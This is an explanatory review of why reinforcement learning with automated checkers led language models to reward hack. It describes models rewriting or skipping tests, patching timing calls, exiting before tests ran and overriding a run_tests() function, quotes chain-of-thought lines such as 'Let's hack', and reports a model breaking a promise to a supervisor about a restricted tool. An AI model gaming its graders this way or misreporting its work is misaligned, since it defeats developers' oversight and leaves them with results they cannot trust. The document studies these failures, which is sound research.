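# Why reinforcement learning with automated checkers produced blatant reward hacking: training length, KL penalties, tool access and checker errors

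## The hacks to be explained and the explanations on offer

An AI system reward hacks when it earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. The problem is older than language models. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon to hit bonus targets, and never finished the race.

Reward hacking in large language models has taken two forms. For several years developers refined their models mainly with human ratings, and the models padded their answers, flattered the user and sounded more confident than they should have. From late 2024 developers trained models much more on tasks that a program can grade, above all mathematics and code. Models then began to cheat in ways that were obvious to anyone reading the transcript. They rewrote the tests that graded them, patched the clock that timed them, and ended programs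 before the tests had run. Researchers have offered five main explanations for this change.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Reinforcement learning treats that distribution as a policy. The policy makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and receives a numerical reward. Training then raises the probability of rollouts like those that scored well. A rollout is one reply for a chatbot, but it may be a long series of edits and test runs for a coding agent (a model that can run commands on a computer).

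In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward starts with people who compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. No company can hire enough people to grade every rollout, so developers train another network, the reward model, to predict what the raters would prefer, and the policy trains against those predictions. The predictions are least reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. To keep the policy away from such text, developers charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

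maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the task, y the response, r the reward model's score and E the average over tasks and responses. The policy is π and the reference model is π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses the policy produces, measured in nats. If the reference model gives a certain response once in a thousand attempts and the policy gives it every time, the divergence on that task is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9 nats. The weight β sets the penalty for each nat. A high β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and setting β to zero removes the penalty.

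Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, a program that runs a test suite or compares a final answer with a known one. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The objective keeps the same form, with the checker's reward R(x, y) replacing r(x, y), although *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of how hacks spread across tasks, notes that RLVR often uses little or no KL term.

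Without that term, the objective is the probability that the checker accepts a response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze what happens when some accepted responses are wrong. If p is the acceptance probability and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, correct responses have probability p(1 − q), but training optimizes only p. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share rises from 10% to 30%, the reward curve rises ten points but the rate of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can tell from the full log of tasks, responses and checker verdicts alone whether any accepted response is wrong. Finding out requires outside knowledge of what a correct answer is, which is why the cases below were discovered by people and monitoring programs that read transcripts, and not from reward curves.

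The algorithm behind much of this training is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, sets it out, and it works in three steps:

1. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, 16 in DeepSeek's runs.
2. The grader scores each attempt, and the algorithm turns the score into an advantage: the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
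3. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on the size of each change and a KL penalty if β is above zero.

If all 16 attempts at a hard task fail, they score the same and the policy learns nothing from the task. If 15 honest attempts fail and one passes by tampering with the test, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest failure gets about −0.26. The cheating attempt then has by far the most influence of any attempt on the update, as an honest success would.

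### What went wrong under human ratings

Wang and colleagues name length, flattery and an authoritative tone among the typical faults of RLHF. Raters tended to like all three and a reward model can detect them easily, so a policy earns more reward by producing more of them, whether or not the answer improves. Developers design around the length problem. DeepSeek, for example, kept preferred and rejected responses to comparable lengths in the 66,000 preference pairs it assembled for its helpfulness reward model.

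Flattery reached a very large audience in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that approved of nearly anything a user said. *Lecture 9* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF gives the example of a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and got warm encouragement. OpenAI withdrew the update within three days. The training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics.

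These faults are subtle because a padded or flattering answer is still an answer, and a reader has to judge how much worse it is than a plain one. (In some experiments, RLHF also taught models to mislead their raters.) But RLHF can also fail obviously. In his essay *OpenAI's o3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recalls that RLHF models optimized too far ended up repeating random tokens. A developer who sees gibberish stops the run or goes back to an earlier version, so the failures that reached users were the milder ones.

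### What went wrong under automated checkers

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published in March 2025 by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the clearest account of reward hacking during a training run. It describes the training of a frontier reasoning model on coding tasks. The researchers had another language model look for signs of cheating in the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts. They found two hacks spreading through the run. One ended the program early, with a signal of success, before all the tests had run. The other raised the exception that a testing framework uses to skip a test, so the test never checked the code. Neither hack depended on what the task asked for, so a policy that had learnt either hack on one problem could use it on the next.

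Models often wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints several examples. In one, the model proposes to "circumvent verify to always return true". In another, which ends with "Let's hack", the model works out that the tests call only the main function and check what it returns, and decides to return success immediately on empty input.

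METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied models near or after the end of training. OpenAI (2025) summarised METR's early findings in the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. According to that summary, o3 attempted to reward hack in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the rate was much higher on a task that asks the agent to speed up a computation on a graphics chip. METR caught o3 successfully tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs of that task. In some of those runs, o3 had patched the timing calls so that they recorded an implausibly short runtime.

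*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR's report of June 2025, found that o3 hacked in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. A hack rate for o3 therefore means little without the tasks it was measured on.

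Misunderstanding of what users wanted does not explain these runs well. METR tried several wordings of the prompt. In the table that Rogero reproduces, the hack rate was 80% under the original wording, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with an instruction to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that the systems "are aware that this cheating behavior is not in line with user intentions". That conclusion is inferred from what the models write, but it is consistent with the failure of plain instructions to stop the hacking.

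Anthropic described a milder pattern in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). In coding work, the model sometimes special-cased the tests, writing code that returned the exact values they expected, and sometimes edited the tests to match its own output. It usually added a special case only after trying several general solutions, failing the tests and debugging, and it often labelled the special case in a code comment. The risk was higher where the tests contradicted each other. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, likewise found much higher hacking rates on problems whose tests demand an arbitrary answer or conflict with the problem's wording. Some of the recorded hacks therefore occurred on tasks that an honest solution could not pass.

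Anthropic is also unusually direct about the origin, stating that special-casing "emerged as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training". Its automated classifiers found the pattern in training transcripts after user testing had missed it, and the company partially mitigated it before launch. The released model therefore probably special-cases less often than the model did during training, but the card gives no rate for either.

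In all these cases, "blatant" describes the act, which can be obvious in the code even when the model's chain of thought doesn't mention it. In a separate experiment, Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions alongside a snippet of grading code that gave away an answer. When the model switched to that answer, its chain of thought scored 0.00 for acknowledging the snippet.

### Five explanations

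The simplest explanation is longer and heavier training. Every grader makes mistakes, and a short run may end before the policy has found them or has been rewarded much for using them. Lambert comes close to this view in his slides *The art of the model*, where he blames Claude 3.7's cheating on "too much reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards" and adds that the training data was imperfect.

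Another explanation is that the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the original, was weakened or removed. A strong penalty greatly reduces the net reward for an exploit that the original model would almost never produce, while a weak one hardly reduces it. *Wrong the Same Way* lists the weak or missing penalty as one way real training departs from theory, but does not treat it as the full explanation.

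Errors in the checker may have caused the hacking. A flawed test suite accepts the same trick every time and gives it full reward, whereas scores from human raters and reward models shift with the wording of a response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports a version of this claim with experiments on deliberately degraded checkers. Policies exploited checkers that accepted incorrect responses, while flaws that preserved the ranking of rollouts did no harm.

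Access to files and tools is the explanation that best fits the details of the cases. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with a command line can sometimes edit the test that grades it or find the answer in the files available to it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across mixed tasks, describes models that recovered the reference solution from the project's version history or from leftover build folders.

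Finally, the model may have learned the exploit before reinforcement learning began. Public code contains many skipped tests and hard-coded values, and training that rewards whatever passes would reinforce such habits if the model already had them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small open models hacked more after they were fine-tuned on example solutions, and more again under RLVR, which fits amplification of an existing habit. However, one of the models hardly hacked at all until the RLVR stage.

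### Why the frontier record cannot choose among them

Training length, the KL penalty, tools, tasks and the grader all changed between the RLHF and RLVR periods, so the contrast between the two periods could be evidence for any of the five explanations.

DeepSeek published more of its settings than most, and they show how closely the changes coincided. It trained R1-Zero, its experimental model, for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, about 5.3 million graded attempts, entirely on rule-based rewards. The KL weight was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift since the last replacement rather than distance from the original model. For the released model, R1, the final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, more steps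 against the preference reward risked reward hacking.

DeepSeek kept training against the reward model short because the reward model was hackable, and let training against rules run long because it trusted the rules more. It had avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. The runs it trained longer were therefore mostly the runs graded by a program, which makes it hard to separate their effects on hacking. Developers cutting some runs short may also explain part of the contrast between subtle and blatant faults.

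Other laboratories publish less. OpenAI's system card mentions "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought" but omits the number of steps, the KL weight and the design of the checkers. Anthropic's card names the process that produced special-casing but gives none of its settings. METR's rates don't supply these details, since METR tested models and did not train them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, also criticizes those rates for not separating the effect of a model's scale from the effects of its training, prompts, architecture or the choice of tasks.

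*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. In each of its four pairs, developers had made one model by training the other to reason. Both models were given eight tasks that could be passed by improper means. The trained model exploited the tasks more often in every pair, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest. This is good evidence that reasoning training raises the hack rate, even on tasks outside that training, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. The checker view would predict the larger increase on coding tasks, since test suites grade code, but so would the models simply having practised more on code than on anything else. The paper leaves open whether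 the models had hacked in training or had carried over habits from honest work.

An often-cited comparison of two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tasks for agents with tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, and R1-Zero had the highest. *EvalSafetyGap* compares that with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and calls the contrast suggestive. But R1-Zero was trained from V3's base model without the supervised fine-tuning that the released V3 received, so the gap could come from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning or from the missing fine-tuning.

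As late as August 2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, proposed, "without claiming causality", that RLVR is why models guess an answer and then check it. It named a controlled training experiment as the natural next step.

Few authors defend a single cause. In his slides, Lambert blames both the amount of training and the quality of the tests, and in his essay on o3 he adds training with tools and perhaps softer graders, such as another language model acting as judge. Wang and colleagues attribute hacking to a combination of a simplified reward, strong optimisation against it, and the mutual adaptation of policy and grader. Such accounts may well be right, but they are hard to test and give a developer little idea of what to change first. Each of the five explanations is easier to test in its strongest form, which is that changing one factor while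 holding the others fixed should make the hacking largely go away. Frontier laboratories have seldom published that experiment, but researchers can run it on small models. *Wrong the Same Way*, for example, keeps a checker's false-positive rate constant and varies only how many tasks share the same wrong answer.

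## The view that longer and heavier training is the main cause

No practical grader rewards exactly what its designers want. Training moves a policy towards the highest-scoring responses, which include both the best responses and the ones that the grader overrates most. Early in a run, the policy can raise its score by getting better at the task. As those gains run out, exploiting the grader's errors becomes the main way to raise it further. Wang and colleagues make the general claim that the gap between measured and true reward grows with the strength of optimisation. On this view, models trained with RLVR cheated openly because developers trained them harder, and RLHF would have failed as badly under equally heavy training.

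The claim is too strong if it covers every imperfect reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through a mild case in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise. The expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by quality's share of the combined variance of quality and noise. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any gain in score is expected to be a gain in quality. That fraction stays the same however hard one selects, so more training wastes effort but never makes the responses worse. Quality falls only if the errors grow in the region towards which training pushes the policy.

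### How reward models fail under pressure

Gao and colleagues showed that this happens with reward models. Measuring it with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of the labels to train much smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the small models and checked how the gold model scored the results.

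They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the small reward model picks one, so the policy itself never changes. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that simple curves fitted the gold reward R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

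Here R is the gain over the starting policy and log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the data. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is written with the same letter. Roughly, α measures how much the policy gains at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it still fitted.

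For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, where the gain is 1.36. The gain falls back to zero when log d = 2, at d = 7.39 and a divergence of 54.6 nats. The small reward model's score rises steadily throughout.

Whatever the curve's constants, the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.72) times the distance d at which it peaked. Gao and colleagues also found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This implies that a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would end with no gain.

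This is the cleanest evidence for the length view, because more training alone turns an improvement into a loss while the policy and the grader stay the same. In the same experiments, the tolerable length of training depended on the size of the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and in the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1. The size of the policy hardly mattered, since policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

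Replacing the reward model during training should also help. If developers train a new one k times at even intervals, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming the constants stay the same between rounds. In the example, a single replacement halfway through would raise the gain at d = 7.39 from zero to about 2.6. The danger therefore comes more from long training against one fixed grader than from long training in general.

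A revision from September 2026 adds the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as a problem of selection. Each possible response has a true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M pairwise comparisons carry information about which responses are good. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference model cannot gain more, on average, than:

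σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K limits how selective the policy can be, and the logarithm limits how much the comparisons can reveal about what to select. A developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of M. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the useful budget. Going further buys nothing in theory and risks over-optimisation in practice. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

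How much training pressure is enough to cause reward hacking therefore depends on the grader. The theorem covers rewards learned from comparisons and gives no limit for training against a checker. No amount of training would cause hacking if the checker were flawless, but the policy could exploit a loophole as soon as it found one.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a grader. The policies they trained were GPT-3 models, which were too weak to do this. A model that rewrites a test suite is manipulating its grader in this way. The curves also describe a gradual decline in quality, whereas the hacks in the RLVR period were separate tricks that a model either used or did not.

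### How much longer the newer runs were

According to its published settings, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 26 times as many steps as it trained R1 with preference rewards in R1's final stage. Across the field, the gap in compute was probably wider than the gap in steps, because reasoning models and coding agents write far more text per rollout than chatbots do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that frontier laboratories are still scaling up reinforcement learning "massively".

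So the argument's premise is sound, at least where figures exist. But DeepSeek chose those lengths according to how much it trusted each grader, and a training step is evidently riskier under some graders than others. If length were the main cause regardless of the grader, DeepSeek should have been more worried about the R1-Zero run.

KL divergence is not a common unit either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and they advised against using KL divergence to compare methods. They added that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could greatly alter its behaviour. Comparisons that hold the grader fixed are therefore more informative than comparisons between the two periods.

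### Frontier models before, during and after training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues give the broadest evidence that reinforcement learning raises the hack rate. They compared four pairs of models and found higher exploit rates after reasoning training in every pair. The pairs were DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3-32B. In two of the coding settings, one unit test had a wrong expected answer, so a model could pass every test only by fitting its code to the mistake. In a sales setting, the model could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

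These pairs test whether reasoning training matters but provide little evidence about how much of it is needed. Each pair compares a model with no reinforcement learning for reasoning to one with a full course, so a tenth of the course might have produced the same increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave the question of how reward hacking changes during training to future work. The OLMo pair showed the smallest increase, but its starting version had already been trained on reasoning transcripts written by QwQ and R1, and may have learned some reward hacking from them before reinforcement learning began. Differences in ability also complicate the comparison, because some of the models without reinforcement learning for reasoning made too little progress on a file-handling task to be able to hack it.

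Højmark and colleagues come closer to measuring how the effect varies with the amount of training. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from an o3 run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. To test how much a checkpoint's behaviour depended on what it had learned about what its grader rewards, they fine-tuned two copies of it on invented articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two. The more the copies' behaviour differed afterwards, the more strongly the checkpoint followed the grader.

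In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs after reading documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The grader's influence on coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, also rose from early to late checkpoints. When the documents instead set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against each other, their influence changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just absorbed the documents better.

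This is the best evidence that something relevant to hacking builds up over a frontier run. The kind of grader and the model's tools probably changed less between checkpoints of one run than between the RLHF and RLVR periods. Still, the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and following the grader's wishes is different from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out that a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward.

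The direction of cause is also uncertain. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack. When the team applied the method to that version, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The rise during the o3 run could therefore have resulted from hacks that training had already rewarded.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) suggests how training length could matter before any hack appears. In its coding environment, models hacked visibly only once they had developed a measurable ability to predict what the checker would accept. If that ability builds up in stages, a short run may end before the hacking starts.

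### A hundred steps on a small model

The main difficulty for the length view is that small experiments have also produced reward hacking. *Steering RL Training*, a project from the training phase of MATS, a research mentoring programme, produced test tampering in Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. The project used 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that a function of the same name in the model's answer would replace the real one. A model could therefore pass by writing a run_tests() that checked nothing. The researchers counted a response as a hack if it passed the model's own version and failed the real tests.

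They trained with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem and 256 rollouts per step. A run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models then hacked 79% of the time on new problems, and in another 14% of cases they gave a correct answer but still replaced the test function. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time. Some replacement functions returned immediately, while others printed the test values without comparing them or checked only the examples in the problem statement.

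Before training, the model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses, about one in 1,100. At that rate, a step of 256 rollouts has about a 21% chance of containing at least one such response (1 − 0.9991^256), and ten steps together have a 90% chance. The true chances are somewhat lower, since the 0.09% includes attempts that didn't count as hacks. Even so, the policy probably found the loophole within the first few dozen steps at most, and training then reinforced it for much of the remaining time. The starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, so hacks had to become roughly 220 times as common to overtake correct answers. That is about eight doublings, or one doubling every 10 to 12 steps.

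The whole run contained 51,200 rollouts, about a hundredth of the number in R1-Zero's training. If a small model can learn to disable its own tests in an afternoon, blatant hacking does not require heavy compute. Developers had enough compute for a run of this size before late 2024.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to when hacking starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 small runs, most of them with the same run_tests loophole, which used about 9,000 GPU-hours in total. They defined onset as the first step at which half the rollouts hack. Starting from the same model, they could shift onset by changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset. With problem orders designed to delay hacking, onset came 96.6% later on average than under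 four ordinary orders, although the loophole was still open. However, more attempts per problem could make onset earlier, as one would expect if heavier sampling finds exploits sooner.

Some small runs take longer to go wrong. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one problem to the next. That weakness would matter less in the run_tests experiment, where the same trick worked on every problem, and this may explain why Qwen3-4B learned it so fast. If so, the variety of loopholes mattered more than the length of training.

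### Rarer exploits need more search

A defender of the length view can reply that the run_tests loophole was easy to find. A hack 100 times rarer would appear in about one response in 110,000. The 200-step run would have only a 37% chance of producing it once or more, while a run with R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would produce it about 48 times. Once the hack is being reinforced, at one doubling every 10 to 12 steps, starting from a rate 100 times lower adds only roughly 65 to 80 steps. The number of responses needed to find a hack grows in proportion to its rarity, but the time needed to amplify it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Long training should therefore matter most for hacks that a model hardly ever tries at first.

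Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, planted an exploit to test how much rarity matters. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They repeated the experiment with six words.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it at the start | Steps until half the stories contained it |
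|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories when the run ended at step 100, and its share was still rising. Prime Intellect concluded that no starting rate above zero makes a hack safe and that rare hacks only take longer to spread. The lowest starting rates are imprecise, since 0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47% would correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. A planted word is also much easier to exploit than most loopholes, because writing "Tuesday" takes no skill. But the search argument predicts this pattern, and the rarer words would have looked harmless if the run had lasted only 20 steps.

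Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that nobody had planted in the grader. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges. Some judges accept a lone bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it, to get the expected number of rewarded uses per step. In all 12 main runs where the policy began to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest expected number. Doubling that number roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern by the time its exploitation took hold.

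One chance discovery of an exploit was therefore far from enough in these runs. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation within 300 steps only after fine-tuning the policy on examples of the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 patterns, and control runs without the fine-tuning showed no exploitation. At the original rate, 5.3 million rollouts would contain about 580 such responses, which is within the range that preceded exploitation. This estimate is rough because the 580 would be split across all 14 patterns, the judge might not accept every one, and the number of rewards needed will vary with the learning rate and other settings. Still, an exploit could look absent in a small experiment and emerge in a run the size of R1-Zero's.

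However, more search doesn't always lead to hacking. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. Seven of the 12 runs on hard problems led to exploitation within 300 steps, and none of the runs on easy problems did. On easy problems, an accepted exploit competes with many correct answers, and GRPO gave it an advantage that was smaller by a factor of about 2.6.

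Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, with a loophole that let the model overwrite its tests. Easier training problems reduced hacking overall, with or without a monitor to detect it. A model that can get its reward by solving the problems has less to gain from hacking, so the same number of training steps can produce more hacking on hard problems than on easy ones.

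Settling whether the frontier hacks needed long runs would require knowing how rare they were at the start. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* proposes comparing a model's hack rate with the total number of completions in a planned run. If the rate is many orders of magnitude too low for the run to produce a hack, the developer can consider the run fairly safe. Such small rates are hard to estimate because a model can write the same hack in many different ways.

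Laboratories have not published starting rates for the best-known cases, but the hacks themselves give some evidence of how much training they needed. The two that spread through OpenAI's coding run, ending the program early and skipping a test, use ordinary commands that any coding model has seen many times, so a model could plausibly have found them in a short run. The timer hack that METR caught in o3 is more likely to have required long training, since the model had to work out how the scoring measured speed and then replace the timing calls without breaking the program.

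## The view that weaker ties to the original model are the main cause

If a model almost never tries a hack before training, the hack can become common only if training makes it far more probable. A KL penalty discourages such large changes from the original model, so it looks like a natural defence against rare exploits. Many developers weakened or dropped the penalty around the time they moved to automated checkers. On this view, the exploits had been available all along, and models began to use them openly because the penalty no longer kept them close to the original model.

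A hack appeared in 0.09% of Qwen3-4B's responses before the model learned to disable its tests. If a model starts at that rate on a task it cannot solve honestly, learning to hack every time makes the hack about 1,111 times as probable. The policy then receives a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 7.0β (β times the natural logarithm of 1,111), so the penalty disappears when β is zero.

The KL penalty is zero at first, because the policy and the reference model are identical, and it grows only as the policy uses the hack more often. It therefore does almost nothing to stop a policy from finding an exploit and can only limit how common the exploit becomes.

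### How the penalty shrank

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established RLHF for following instructions, used a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.02. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, used 0.04. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek lowered the weight to 0.001 and kept updating the reference model. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, omits the KL penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and the Allen Institute's Olmo among the projects that later dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They say the projects dropped it because it slows training and may not improve the result. They consider removing it risky when the grader is a reward model or another language model.

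Most open frontier pipelines still contain a KL penalty or something close to it, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. These include the pipelines of DeepSeek and Kimi (the models of the Chinese company Moonshot). Some research recipes from 2026 include the penalty and others omit it, sometimes within one project. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used no penalty in its prompted experiments and a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.01 in experiments that first fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents.

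The closed laboratories have published no such record. UK AISI points out that early published work in the field used a KL penalty, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI used one to train o3 or Anthropic used one to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So for the best-known cases of blatant hacking, the premise that training weakened the tie to the original model is a guess.

The published values of β are also hard to compare because the rewards were on different scales. InstructGPT used a learned score with no fixed range, while GRPO rescaled DeepSeek's rewards. It is more useful to compare the policies that different values of β would lead to.

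### How strong a penalty would have to be

For a single task, the penalised objective, E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's reference probability by e^(R(y)/β) and dividing by the total Z, so that the probabilities sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective turns it into:

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

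The policy does not affect the first term. The second term is never above zero and equals zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the formula multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β).

In the example, the odds of a hack start at about 1 to 1,110. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 multiplies those odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the best policy hacks on all but fewer than one in 10^18 attempts. The table gives the results for other values of β.

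| β | Cost of always hacking (reward is 1) | Share of hacks under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | more than 99.99% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | more than 99.99% |
| 0.04 | 0.28 | more than 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 95% |
| 0.143 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 12% |
| 0.41 | 2.88 | 1% |

Keeping hacks to 1% of responses requires a β of about 0.41, roughly 20 times InstructGPT's value and 400 times R1-Zero's. At the values developers used, the KL penalty would have been too weak to prevent even a much rarer hack. With β at 0.02, the reward gained by always hacking exceeds the penalty unless the hack starts out rarer than about one in 5 × 10^21 responses.

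The formula does not distinguish correct solutions from hacks. A β of 0.41 would also hold a correct solution to 1% if the model initially found it 0.09% of the time. On a problem that the model already solves 20% of the time, the same penalty would limit the success rate to about 74%, while training without it could approach 100%.

The formula also implies that responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β, and *Wrong the Same Way* uses this result as its baseline. If honest solutions to a problem start at 20% and hacks at 0.09%, honest solutions outnumber hacks by 222 to 1 both before training and under the best policy. A weaker penalty raises both shares without changing their ratio, so in theory it leads to widespread hacking only on problems where the model has little chance of an honest pass.

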